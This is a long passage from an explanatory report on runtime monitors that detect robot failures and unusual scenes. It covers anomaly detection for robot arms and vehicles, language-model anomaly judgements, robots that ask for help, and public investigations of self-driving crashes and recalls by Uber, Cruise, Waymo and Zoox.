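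The researchers also tried ReAP on a physical robot controlled by π0.5. These are the balanced accuracies:

| Monitor | Folding cloth | Stacking plates | Picking up cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | 0.613 | 0.721 | 0.546 |
| logpZO | 0.650 | 0.893 | 0.632 |
| FIPER | 0.513 | 0.759 | 0.800 |
| SAFE | 0.688 | 0.892 | 0.681 |
| ReAP | 0.713 | 0.900 | 0.800 |

Without a monitor, the robot succeeded in 60, 75 and 50 per cent of its attempts at the three tasks. ReAP's predictor added about 14 milliseconds to the 67 that the policy took to make a plan. STAC took 224 milliseconds in total because it samples many plans. A slow monitor may not finish checking a movement before the robot makes it.

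### Monitors in unfamiliar conditions

A monitor learns from particular rollouts too, so its judgements can become unreliable when conditions change. New lighting can push its false alarm rate above the calibrated limit, as with the robot calibrated in June and used in December. A monitor may also miss failures in a cluttered kitchen if they produce different features from failures in a tidy laboratory.

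Novelty-based monitors work especially poorly on new tasks. Park and colleagues tested several on OpenVLA in simulation. The balanced accuracy of the Mahalanobis score was 0.67 on familiar tasks but 0.51 on unfamiliar ones, barely better than guessing. That of a nearest-neighbour score fell from 0.76 to 0.64. Novelty does little to distinguish success from failure on an unfamiliar task because a successful rollout can look as novel as a failed one.

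Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tried to prepare SAFE for such changes with contrast sets, which are rollouts where researchers deliberately alter the scene or the instruction and run the policy again. In experiments with a physical Franka arm, they placed a soft toy or a marker pen near the target, changed the background, or replaced "pick up the cube and place it in the bowl" with "grab the cube and drop it inside the bowl". They used these rollouts to train the monitor and set its thresholds.

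Successful contrast rollouts are as useful as failed ones. They can teach a monitor that a soft toy on the table is harmless, and they raise the threshold if harmless changes tend to produce higher scores. For the dishwasher robot, engineers could include successful rollouts with mugs in many colours, so that a turquoise one is less likely to trigger an alarm.

The number of physical rollouts was small. For π0, the researchers had 44 ordinary rollouts for training and 42 for calibration, and added 32 and 30 altered ones. They then tested the monitors under larger changes, including new objects, new tasks and different lighting. The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision and the detection rate and has a maximum of 1, averaged over nine threshold settings:

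| Policy and setting | SAFE | SAFECAST | Always raising an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| π0, physical | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST, physical | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

SAFECAST beat SAFE in all four settings. On the physical robot, SAFE did worse than a monitor that always raises an alarm, and so did SAFECAST with π0. That comparison is partly unfair, because most of the physical rollouts failed and F1 does not count successful rollouts in which a monitor correctly raised no alarm. On a separate score for how well the monitors distinguished successes from failures, SAFECAST improved on SAFE in all nine settings. For π0 on the physical robot, that score rose from 0.26 to 0.38. It is not comparable with an ordinary AUROC, since a monitor that always raises an alarm scores 0 on it instead of 0.5.

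Changing both the scene and the wording worked better than changing only one. The researchers also trained a monitor on simulated rollouts and calibrated it on a smaller number of physical ones. This worked better than using only the physical rollouts, so engineers may not have to make a real robot fail hundreds of times.

Contrast sets prepare a monitor for the kinds of change that someone thought to include. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor may still fail under other changes, and that contrast sets do not restore the conformal guarantee. The monitor depends less on foresight than a list of rules does, because it improved even when the test conditions differed from the contrast sets. But if no contrast rollout has anything inside a mug, there is little reason to expect the monitor to respond to a hearing aid in one.

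### Acting on an alarm

In the physical ReAP experiment, the researchers recorded the alarms but let the robot continue. They could compare all the monitors on the same rollouts, but they could not tell how many failures an alarm would have prevented. Seligmann and colleagues also left recovery for future work, suggesting that a person could take over after an alarm.

Stopping is often a reasonable fallback for an arm bolted to a table, but it may be dangerous for a humanoid robot, which needs power to stay upright. CMU Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits* describes PRISM, a monitor that estimates whether a humanoid can stop safely. Before cutting the power, operators have the robot stand with its arms at its sides, but even that can be risky if the floor is slippery, people are close by or the robot is holding something. The researchers used simulations to find situations where stopping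 would be unsafe, and Siemens demonstrated the monitor on a commercial humanoid. PRISM can warn an operator while the robot can still stop safely.

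## Experiments with language models that say what is unusual

Most of the monitors on robot arms output a score. A high score can stop a robot, but it does not show whether the cause was a hearing aid, a wet glass or a loose camera, so neither the robot nor its owner knows what to do next. A language model can name the problem. Sentinel uses a vision-language model to assess a robot's progress, and other researchers have asked such models more broadly whether anything in a scene is odd and whether it matters.

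### Traffic lights on a truck

A Tesla's display once showed a stream of traffic lights passing through the car. The lights were real, but they were switched off and being carried by a truck. Other Teslas braked suddenly for pictures of stop signs on billboards. In *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023) call such cases semantic anomalies, which are unusual combinations of familiar things, like the deer in a city street. Despite the similar name, they need not involve a semantic shift. The Tesla's vision system arguably identified the traffic lights correctly, so a check on that system alone would have found no error.

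Their monitor first used an object detector to turn each camera image into a list of short descriptions, such as "a cyclist on the sidewalk". Then a language model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, answered four questions about each item: whether it is common, whether it can influence the vehicle, whether the vehicle can drive safely near it, and whether it could cause an unsafe manoeuvre. The prompt included worked answers, such as one about a pedestrian carrying a bright green balloon that the car might mistake for a green light.

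For the dishwasher robot, the answers might be:

| Question | Turquoise mug | White mug with a hearing aid inside |
|---|---|---|
| Is this common when loading a dishwasher? | Yes, mugs come in many colours | No |
| Can it affect what the robot should do? | No | Yes, the hearing aid would go into the wash |
| Can the robot load it safely? | Yes | No, the wash could ruin the hearing aid |
| Could loading it cause harm? | No | Yes |

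No engineer has to write a rule about hearing aids, or the general rules of relevance that Dreyfus thought impossible to write.

Elhafsi and colleagues tested the monitor in a driving simulator, with stop signs on billboards, traffic lights on trucks, and strange objects such as an elephant or an aeroplane in the next lane. They compared it with the Mahalanobis score and with SCOD, which estimates how uncertain the object detector is. The results are in per cent:

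| | Language model | SCOD | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs on billboards detected | 94 | 13 | 31 |
| Traffic lights on trucks detected | 84 | 63 | 47 |
| Strange objects detected | 100 | 7 | 67 |
| All anomalies detected | 92 | 30 | 48 |
| False alarm rate | 22 | 7 | 21 |

Detection was easier than it sounds, because the researchers counted an anomaly as detected if the model flagged any image while the anomaly was in view. They counted false alarms image by image. The monitor checked two images a second, so a false alarm rate of 22 per cent means a false alarm about every 2.3 seconds on average. The rate was highest on drives with ordinary traffic lights, at 46 per cent of images.

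The language model caught only 9 per cent of the object detector's mistakes, compared with 80 per cent for SCOD at a similar false alarm rate. A robot would therefore need both kinds of monitor.

In a second experiment, a simulated arm had to put coloured blocks into bowls while an extra object lay on the table. Some of the extra objects resembled a block or a bowl, such as a spatula with a square purple head when the blocks were purple. The language model flagged 86 per cent of the lookalikes and 16 per cent of the other objects. An autoencoder flagged 51 per cent of the lookalikes and 24 per cent of the others.

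But the alarms did not predict which attempts would fail. With a lookalike on the table, the language model raised an alarm in 83 per cent of failed attempts and 90 per cent of successful ones. One reason is that the prompt told it to flag any similarity "just in case". Another is that the arm often failed for no clear reason, for example by reaching repeatedly for an empty part of the table. It failed about 30 per cent of the time even with no extra object. A person looking at the scene could not have predicted those failures either.

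### A fast check and a slower judgement

A language model that writes out its reasoning can take several seconds, which is too long for a drone or car to continue without reacting. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) split the work between a fast check for anything unusual and a slower judgement about whether it is dangerous.

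The fast check uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces from a text, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Engineers store the embeddings of scenes that the robot has handled safely. In the simplest version, the novelty score of a new scene *x* depends on the most similar stored scene:

novelty(*x*) = −max over stored scenes *i* of cos(e(*x*), eᵢ)

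Here e(*x*) is the embedding of the new scene, eᵢ is the embedding of a stored scene, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. If the threshold is −0.85, a scene whose best match has a cosine of 0.97 scores −0.97 and passes, while one whose best match has a cosine of 0.70 scores −0.70 and sets off an alarm. The researchers set the threshold so that 5 per cent of the stored scenes would score above it when compared with the rest.

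These are some of their results on the simulated driving scenes from the earlier study, in per cent:

| Method | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text embeddings from MPNet, a small model | 69 | 5 |
| Text embeddings from Mistral, a larger model | 95 | 5 |
| GPT-4, answering immediately | 74 | 19 |
| GPT-4V, reasoning from the image | 89 | 10 |
| Image embeddings from CLIP | 86 | 5 |
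| Image embeddings from CLIP, on unfamiliar routes | 99 | 57 |

Mistral's embeddings did better than GPT-4, although they had the advantage of correct object descriptions from the simulator. The last two rows differ only in the stored scenes. CLIP rarely raised a false alarm when these included ordinary images from the test routes, but it flagged more than half of the ordinary images when the stored scenes all came from other routes, because the streets looked slightly different. Text descriptions avoid this problem by leaving out most of what a street looks like, but they can also leave out important details, such as a hearing aid in a scene described only as "a mug on the counter".

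After an alarm, a larger language model decides whether the robot should continue or use one of several fallbacks. When GPT-4 was given text descriptions of an air taxi's surroundings and wrote out its reasoning, it chose a fallback for 89 per cent of dangerous anomalies, such as a fighter jet, and for 10 per cent of harmless ones, such as an airliner on a known route. Without written reasoning, the figures were 65 and 6 per cent. Llama 2, a much smaller model, chose a fallback for 52 per cent of the dangerous anomalies and 46 per cent of the harmless ones, so it was hardly better than guessing.

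The robot keeps moving while it waits for this decision, and may pass the last point where it could turn aside or stop before the answer arrives. Sinha and colleagues solved this with a planner that works out a path to every available fallback. After an alarm, all these paths must be identical for as long as the language model might take to answer, so the robot can follow the shared part without committing to one fallback. In practice, it tends to slow down. In 500 simulated drone flights, the drone always reached the fallback that the language model selected. It did so in 23 per cent of flights with a planner that ignored the delay, and in 15 per cent with one that planned a fallback only after finding a danger.

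The researchers proved that the robot will reach the chosen fallback if the answer arrives within the assumed time. The proof does not cover whether the choice is sensible.

They also flew a real drone that had to land on a red box. When a second drone was already on the box, the first landed on a blue box instead, and when both boxes were occupied, it hovered in a waiting area. In another flight, a keyboard lay on the ground among a bicycle tyre, a football and other clutter. The keyboard was absent from the stored scenes, so it set off the fast check, but the language model decided that it did not matter and the drone landed as planned, just as a kitchen robot should carry on when it sees a turquoise mug. The drone detected something new, described it, judged whether it mattered and responded, but engineers had supplied the possible responses in advance.

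### Robots that ask for help

Sometimes a robot's best response is to ask a question. If someone tells it to put the bowl in the microwave and there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal, guessing could start a fire. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) used conformal calibration to decide when a robot should ask.

A language model first proposes four possible actions, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability. To calibrate the robot, engineers collect *n* situations in which they know the right answer and calculate for each

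score = 1 − probability of the correct option

With 99 situations and a target of 85 per cent, the threshold is the 85th-smallest score. If it is 0.8, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2. The robot acts if only one option remains and otherwise asks a person to choose.

Suppose the description mentions a hearing aid in the mug, and the model gives these invented probabilities:

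| Option | Ordinary mug | Mug with a hearing aid |
|---|---|---|
| Load the mug | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Leave it on the counter | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Empty it into the bin | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Put it in the sink | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| An option not listed here | 0.005 | 0.03 |

The robot loads the ordinary mug without asking. The model's first choice is to load the other mug too, but it is uncertain enough that a second option stays in the set, so the robot asks. The robot can therefore ask even when the model's first choice is wrong.

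Ren and colleagues tried this on a physical arm that sorted toy food by a person's preferences and on a mobile robot in an office kitchen:

| | Sorting toy food | Office kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 75% | 85% |
| Correct plans, with help | 76% | 87% |
| Completed tasks, with help | 74% | 76% |
| Completed tasks, without help | 38% | 51% |
| Attempts in which the robot asked for help | 92% | 67% |

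The kitchen robot met its target for plans but not for completed tasks, because it sometimes chose the right action and then carried it out badly. The robots often asked for help because the researchers had made many of the instructions ambiguous. A simpler rule, which added options until their probabilities reached a chosen total, got the same share of plans right but needed help in 81 per cent of kitchen attempts. When the researchers substituted GPT-3.5, which was strongly biased towards certain answer letters, the planner asked for help in 86 per cent of cases but still met the target for plans.

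The guarantee assumes that new situations come from the same source as the calibration situations, that the text includes every relevant object, and that the person answers correctly. The hearing aid could violate the first two assumptions. If the robot's description were only "a white mug", the model would give "load the mug" a probability near 1 and the robot would not ask. The robot also needs someone available to answer, which is why robotaxi companies employ remote helpers.

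Three years later, developers were testing whether commercial robot models ask for help. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), Google DeepMind's July 2026 announcement, was about humanoid control and teamwork. IT Brief UK reported that the testing covered whether a robot requests human intervention when it is uncertain.

### General models as robot controllers

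Elhafsi et al. and Sinha et al. used language models to monitor robots that other programs controlled, whereas Ren et al. had the language model itself plan the robot's actions. Many humanoids now use one model to plan and a VLA to turn the plan into movements, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026). A separate monitor may be unnecessary if the planning model can recognise a hearing aid during a task and takes into account that water would damage it.

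Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested how well general models control a robot by themselves. Nine models wrote code to operate a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then made ten scored attempts at each task, each in a new scene with a different room, lighting, layout and task details. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

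Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model walked the robot to its goal without disturbing the packages on the way. But the nine models put a dish in a dishwasher in only five of 90 attempts, and none of them ended with any laundry in the washing machine.

These scenes were unfamiliar only in ordinary ways, such as containing a turquoise mug. None of the ten tasks required a model to detect anything out of place, so the results include no detection or false alarm rates for oddities. The dishwasher task counts as a success if the dish rests in the rack and the robot's hands are clear of it, so loading a mug with a hearing aid inside would still count as a success.

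Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that, in an extra experiment, seven of the nine models handled a dish too roughly and broke it at least once, even though they had been told it was fragile.

Other tests showed the same gap between knowledge and movement. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes GPT-6 Astra's results on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks. Astra did very well on tasks that needed general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but struggled with precise work. The best specialised robot models were more precise but could not handle changes in a task's meaning. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller that has already learned to move. Dir.bg's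 *Хуманоидни роботи на Unitree вече рисуват и играят шах без предварително обучение* reports that Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, also considers precise movement a bigger obstacle than reasoning.

Specialised systems are much more reliable at repetitive work. Google DeepMind's newest robot model handled car parts in Mercedes-Benz factories with a success rate of 96 per cent. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced it as the company's most capable VLA. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* quotes Kanishka Rao, a DeepMind director, as expecting the last 4 per cent to be difficult. In a kitchen handling 60 items a day, a 4 per cent failure rate would mean two or three failures daily. The developers made the training more varied by using Gemini 4 Argon to build thousands of simulations from real camera data, which helped the robots adapt to new tasks and conditions.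 The 96 per cent success rate does not measure whether a robot would notice a foreign object among the parts.

DeepMind also used 1,500 prompts to test whether people could trick the system into dangerous actions. UA.News reports a safety rate of 98.8 per cent with Argon in the system, compared with 73.5 per cent for the earlier Gemini Robotics ER 2. This result is relevant to harmful commands, such as taking away someone's mobility aid, whereas "Load the dishwasher" is a harmless command and the danger comes from the mug.

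Models have scored lower on tests with hazards in the scene. In ResponsibleRobotBench, which includes electrical faults, fires and risks to people, the best model completed 64 per cent of tasks safely, according to Stanford University's AI Index figures reported in Bug.hr's *Humanoidni roboti ne uspijevaju dovršiti skoro 90 posto kućanskih zadataka*. A model can fail such a test by missing the hazard, misjudging it or handling it clumsily, so the score does not separately measure the ability to notice hazards.

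### What counts as new to a model trained on the web

One objection to all these results is that the supposed surprises may not have been new to the language model. Elhafsi and colleagues took the cases of the traffic lights on the truck and the stop signs on billboards from reports posted online. The model may have read about either case in training and recalled it. If so, the results would be weak evidence that it can recognise situations nobody has described.

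This may not matter to a robot's owner. Novelty is always relative to some body of experience, which in the method of Sinha and colleagues is the robot's own record of safe scenes. A hearing aid in a mug is new relative to that record, however many web pages describe hearing aids. The model's web training allows it to identify the object and infer that water would damage it. Similarly, Schmitt's years of geology before he went to the Moon helped him to recognise the soil there as unusual.

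The number of combinations also limits how much a model can recall. A thousand household objects in a thousand places make a million pairs, and people have written about only a small share of them. To judge an unfamiliar pair, the model has to combine what it has learned about the object and the place.

Games that were new to the model also provide direct evidence. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra worked out the mechanics of unfamiliar games and wrote them down as logical rules. It scored 62.7 per cent when it could carry forward only notes that it chose to keep, and 99.9 per cent with a setup that also preserved its earlier reasoning. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels. Recall of old incidents cannot easily explain these results. However, a game allows a player to experiment, while a robot that experimented to find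 out whether a hot wash ruins a hearing aid would destroy the hearing aid.

The objection is stronger for physical surprises that nobody has described. Fauna Robotics had taught a robot to walk on almost every surface, but the robot tripped on one very high-friction, textured carpet. Language models are trained on text about carpets, but that text contains little about how a particular pile grips a particular robot's foot. The company responded by buying a lot of carpets, which extends the robot's training but doesn't prepare it for the next odd surface.

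The original claim was that a robot can handle only what its makers foresaw. A model trained on the web weakens that claim considerably, because the makers no longer have to think of hearing aids as long as other people have written about them. An object invented after the model was trained is a harder test, and the recreated Tesla incidents do not test that case.

### Invented and overlooked oddities

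Language models can also be wrong about what is unusual. Elhafsi and colleagues' monitor once flagged "a building by the road" because it might block the car's view, although it treated similar buildings as normal in other images. It flagged a "house on the sidewalk" as if the house were blocking the way. It also passed a picture of a stop sign on a billboard as normal, on the grounds that the car should be able to obey stop signs. The researchers could reverse the results for the building and the billboard by listing the same objects in a different order.

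The explanations also did not always show what the model had taken into account. They often closely followed the example answers in the prompt. When the researchers removed these examples, the model's answers became more inventive but less relevant and reliable.

Many of the errors, however, came from inaccurate descriptions of the scene. The object detector sometimes reported things "on a billboard" when the scene had no billboard. When the researchers supplied correct descriptions from the simulator, the same language model detected all 50 anomalies and its false alarm rate fell from 22 to 8 per cent. The lower rate still means a false alarm about every six seconds on average, but the improvement shows that better vision would help a great deal.

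The descriptions were also limited by the object detector's vocabulary. Engineers had to list the things and places it should look for, so an object missing from the list might never be described to the language model. They therefore still had to foresee what might appear, though a vocabulary is much easier to write than a set of rules. Models that take images directly, as GPT-4V already did in 2024 and current controllers do, don't need this vocabulary. They can still overlook a small object at the bottom of a mug if the image resolution is too low or nothing prompts them to look inside.

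Checking in two stages reduces false alarms, as with the robot that tilted a mug for a second look. Suppose the fast check flags 5 per cent of ordinary items and the slower model wrongly treats 10 per cent of those as dangerous. A robot that handles 60 items a day would consult the slower model about three times a day and stop needlessly about 110 times a year. If the fast check catches 95 per cent of dangerous items and the slower model confirms 89 per cent of those, the robot stops for about 85 per cent of the dangerous items. These rates come from simulated vehicles, and the calculation assumes the two stages make independent mistakes, so the robot could perform much worse in a real kitchen.

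### Delay in metres

Sinha and colleagues measured how long each part of their system took with a small computer suitable for a drone. The distances below are for a car at 15 metres per second, or 54 kilometres per hour:

| Step | Average delay | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Object detector and MPNet embedding | 0.053 s | 0.8 m |
| Object detector and Mistral embedding | 0.345 s | 5.2 m |
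| GPT-3.5 with written reasoning | 3.10 s | 46.5 m |
| GPT-4 with written reasoning | 18.88 s | 283 m |

Mistral therefore has a better detection rate but needs an extra 4.4 metres. The GPT models ran on remote servers, so their delays also depended on the network.

If the car brakes hard, at 6 metres per second squared, it needs another 19 metres to stop. A car that waited for GPT-3.5 at full speed before braking would travel about 66 metres in all, including the fast check. If it instead slows gently, at 3 metres per second squared, as soon as the fast check raises an alarm, it will have travelled 33 metres and be moving at 5.7 metres per second when the answer arrives. Braking hard, it can then stop in another 3 metres, for a total of 36 metres. A car slowing the same way while waiting for GPT-4 would stop after about 38 metres, long before the answer arrived.

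Slowing down early therefore makes a slow model usable, but only where slowing down is safe. In the simulations by Elhafsi and colleagues, the anomalies were dangerous because they made the car stop in places such as a motorway or the middle of a junction. Frequent alarms would also be a problem. If the fast check runs ten times a second and flags 5 per cent of ordinary scenes, it raises an alarm every two seconds on average, although the alarms would probably cluster because successive images are similar.

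Delay remains a limitation in 2026. Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers, and *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on the MIT website, attributes the long gaps between a language model's commands to a robot to slow reasoning and limited internet speeds. How engineers connect the model to the robot can matter as much as the model itself. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment by Robocurve in which GPT-6.2 Astra used physical arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. With new controls that let it send several commands without waiting for a new response each time, it succeeded in all 10 and took 4 minutes. However, if the model receives no new picture until a batch of commands ends, it cannot respond to anything that happens during the batch.

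In a kitchen, how much the delay matters depends on the surprise. A glass that slides off a 90-centimetre counter hits the floor in 0.43 seconds, so only a fast reflex could save it. But a hearing aid in a mug is in no danger until the wash begins, so the robot has time to consult the model. Even at GPT-4's 2024 speed, three consultations a day would take less than a minute in total.

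## Records and investigations of robots in use

Self-driving cars have produced some of the most detailed public records of how robots handle unforeseen situations outside the laboratory. Their computers log what the sensors detect and how the software interprets it. In the United States, manufacturers also have to report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes the reports. With a good enough log, investigators can work out whether a car failed to detect something unusual, identify it, judge whether it mattered or respond well.

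### A woman pushing a bicycle

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was using to test its self-driving software hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a lit road, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigated the crash, obtained the car's data. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists how the software classified her as the car approached at about 44 miles an hour:

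| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
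| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane |

The software never labelled her a pedestrian. It predicted an object's path from its label and recent positions, but discarded those positions whenever the label changed. Each new label therefore deleted the record of her movement across the road. The software generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along its lane and that an unknown object would stay where it was. If it had consistently labelled her a pedestrian, it could have predicted from her speed that she would cross the car's path.

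The car had room to stop 3.9 seconds before impact, when it was 74 metres away. Uber's software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared and increase its braking at up to 5 metres per second cubed. Within those limits, stopping from 20 metres per second (45 miles an hour) takes about 42 metres. By the time the software predicted a collision, the car was little more than 20 metres from the point of impact.

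The software then withheld braking for one second, during which the car covered most of the remaining distance. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The software was supposed to use the second to check the hazard and look for another path. The person in the driver's seat could take over during that time, but the software didn't alert her when the delay began. Afterwards, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking no longer could, so the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

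The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly and for switching off the Volvo's own emergency braking without fully replacing it.

The sensors detected the woman, and the main failure was in working out what she was. The software's response then made things worse. A kitchen robot can take a second look with almost no harm, but at this speed the car travelled about 19 metres in the time that took. The software had categories for pedestrians and bicyclists, so the woman was not an unforeseen kind of object, but it failed on a person pushing a bicycle.

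The software changed its label for the woman at least seven times in under five seconds, a sign that it had failed to interpret the scene. A runtime monitor that counted the changes could have slowed the car without identifying what was in the road, much as Sentinel raises an alarm when a robot's successive plans disagree. Uber later changed the software so that it kept an object's earlier positions when the label changed. Fortune (2019) reported Uber's statement that the revised software would have identified the woman and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact.

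### A misread collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car ran her over, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while trying to pull over. The consulting firm Exponent analysed the data for a report that Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines Exponent's findings with those of a law firm into a single timeline.

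The car began tracking the woman 38 seconds before it hit her. At 4.8 seconds before it hit her, the software predicted that her path and that of a Nissan in the next lane could meet, but it did not account for a possible collision between them. The Nissan struck her about two seconds later. The software then lost track of her intermittently, and it last labelled her correctly 0.3 seconds before the car hit her.

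The car did brake, because it detected something in the road ahead and treated it as a possible person. Marron and colleagues recommend this sort of general rule. But the car had slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 miles an hour when it hit her.

Exponent concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid the woman even if it had reacted to the first collision, and that a reasonable human driver probably could not have avoided her. Koopman disagrees, citing a calculation elsewhere in Exponent's analysis. The woman entered the lane 21.5 feet in front of the car, which was travelling at 18.4 miles an hour. Stopping in that distance requires a deceleration of about 5.2 metres per second squared if the brakes act at once, and about 6.9 if they take 0.2 seconds to act. Most cars can brake that hard on a dry road.

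The second movement, which began a twentieth of a second after the car stopped, is easier to judge because the car was already stationary. The software detected a collision and used tracking data from just before the impact to determine which side of the car had been hit. At that point the lidar could detect only the woman's raised leg, and the software wrongly located her beside the car. Cruise had programmed the car to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision like this one, but to pull over after a side collision. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its map marked the edge of the lane wrongly.

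To avoid this mistake, the software needed the woman's location. Losing the label "pedestrian" did not cause the mistake, because the software treated a collision with anything other than a vehicle as a collision with a person. One of the cameras showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected but did not identify them. Exponent acknowledged that an attentive driver would have known there had been an impact and investigated before driving on.

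A much simpler check limited the harm. The woman's body made one wheel turn differently from the others, and the software stopped the car when it detected the mismatch. Koopman says the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet. The check compared wheel speeds and had nothing to do with people. Similarly, the simulated robot in Karg and Kirsch's kitchen detected the effects of a collision without any expectation about collisions.

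The car mischaracterised the situation, as the car in Tempe had, and its fallback response caused a second injury. After a fault, a car tries to reach what engineers call a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop and does not guarantee the lowest risk. Pulling out of traffic is sensible after a minor scrape but can be dangerous after the car has hit someone, because that person may be underneath it.

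Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered the software in 950 vehicles. The remedy was a software update, and Cruise said the car would have stayed where it was if it had had the update.

### One towed truck, two collisions

Nobody was hurt in the third case. On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards, at an angle that left the pickup partly in the next lane. A driverless Waymo car came up behind and hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup.

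Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes both collisions to a wrong prediction of how the towed pickup would move, caused by the persistent mismatch between its orientation and the tow truck's. A vehicle normally goes roughly where its wheels point, but a towed one goes where the tow truck pulls it. So the software failed to identify what was unusual about a familiar object. A detector that only checked whether the object was a truck would not have detected the problem.

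A score that compared the pickup's predicted and actual movements might have done better. If the software predicted that the pickup would move out of the way but the pickup stayed at the same angle, the prediction error would have persisted. HYDRA used this kind of error to detect a change in gravity. However, neither Waymo's blog post nor its recall report gives the size of the errors, so it is impossible to tell whether an alarm would have come in time.

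Two collisions within minutes also show a weakness of fleets. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake, whereas human drivers would have approached the pickup with different habits and different experience of tow trucks. But a fleet can also receive the same correction. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the company updated all 444 affected vehicles between 20 December and 12 January.

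### Water and smoke

Larger fleets have since encountered more kinds of problems. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40-mile-an-hour road. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water it might not be able to cross and drove on at a lower speed. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away in San Antonio.

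This is an unusually clear case of a robot detecting and identifying a hazard but not responding well to it. Better novelty detection would not have changed the outcome. The car slowed down, as Marron and colleagues suggest for confusing situations, but slowing down helps only if it leads to another action, such as stopping, turning round or calling someone.

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. While it worked on a permanent fix, it used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars off fast roads when those roads might flood. A month after the incident, Waymo suspended its whole service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas (SFist, 2026).

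The remedy reduces the number of unforeseen situations, as the orderly layout of a factory does, but it does not make the machine better at handling them. This can be the right decision. It is more practical for a taxi company, which can cancel a journey, than for a household, which would have to keep objects such as hearing aids out of its kitchen.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had the opposite problem two months later, when a car failed to detect a hazard or detected it too late. On 20 June, one of its empty cars drove into heavy smoke that hid a fire scene, where nobody had yet put out traffic cones. It braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote worker then guided it as it reversed out. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) identifies the fault as software that may not detect and respond to heavy smoke. Smoke has no firm outline, so a program that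 divides a scene into separate objects may find nothing to label.

The recall covered all 105 of the company's driverless cars on public roads. Zoox reviewed its records and found no similar event. It first tightened its measures to keep cars away from active fires, then prepared a software update to improve smoke detection. TTNews' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke* reported in July that the update had gone out to the whole fleet. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reported that the top US vehicle safety official had complained the week before of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles getting in the way of emergency workers.

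### Fixes that did not hold

Recalls look a lot like what Dennett described, where designers patch a machine after each failure. A good way to test how much a machine has learned about a kind of situation is therefore to see how well a patch for one failure protects against the next variation.

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing motorway ramps and into construction zones. On 18 May, seven more entered lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

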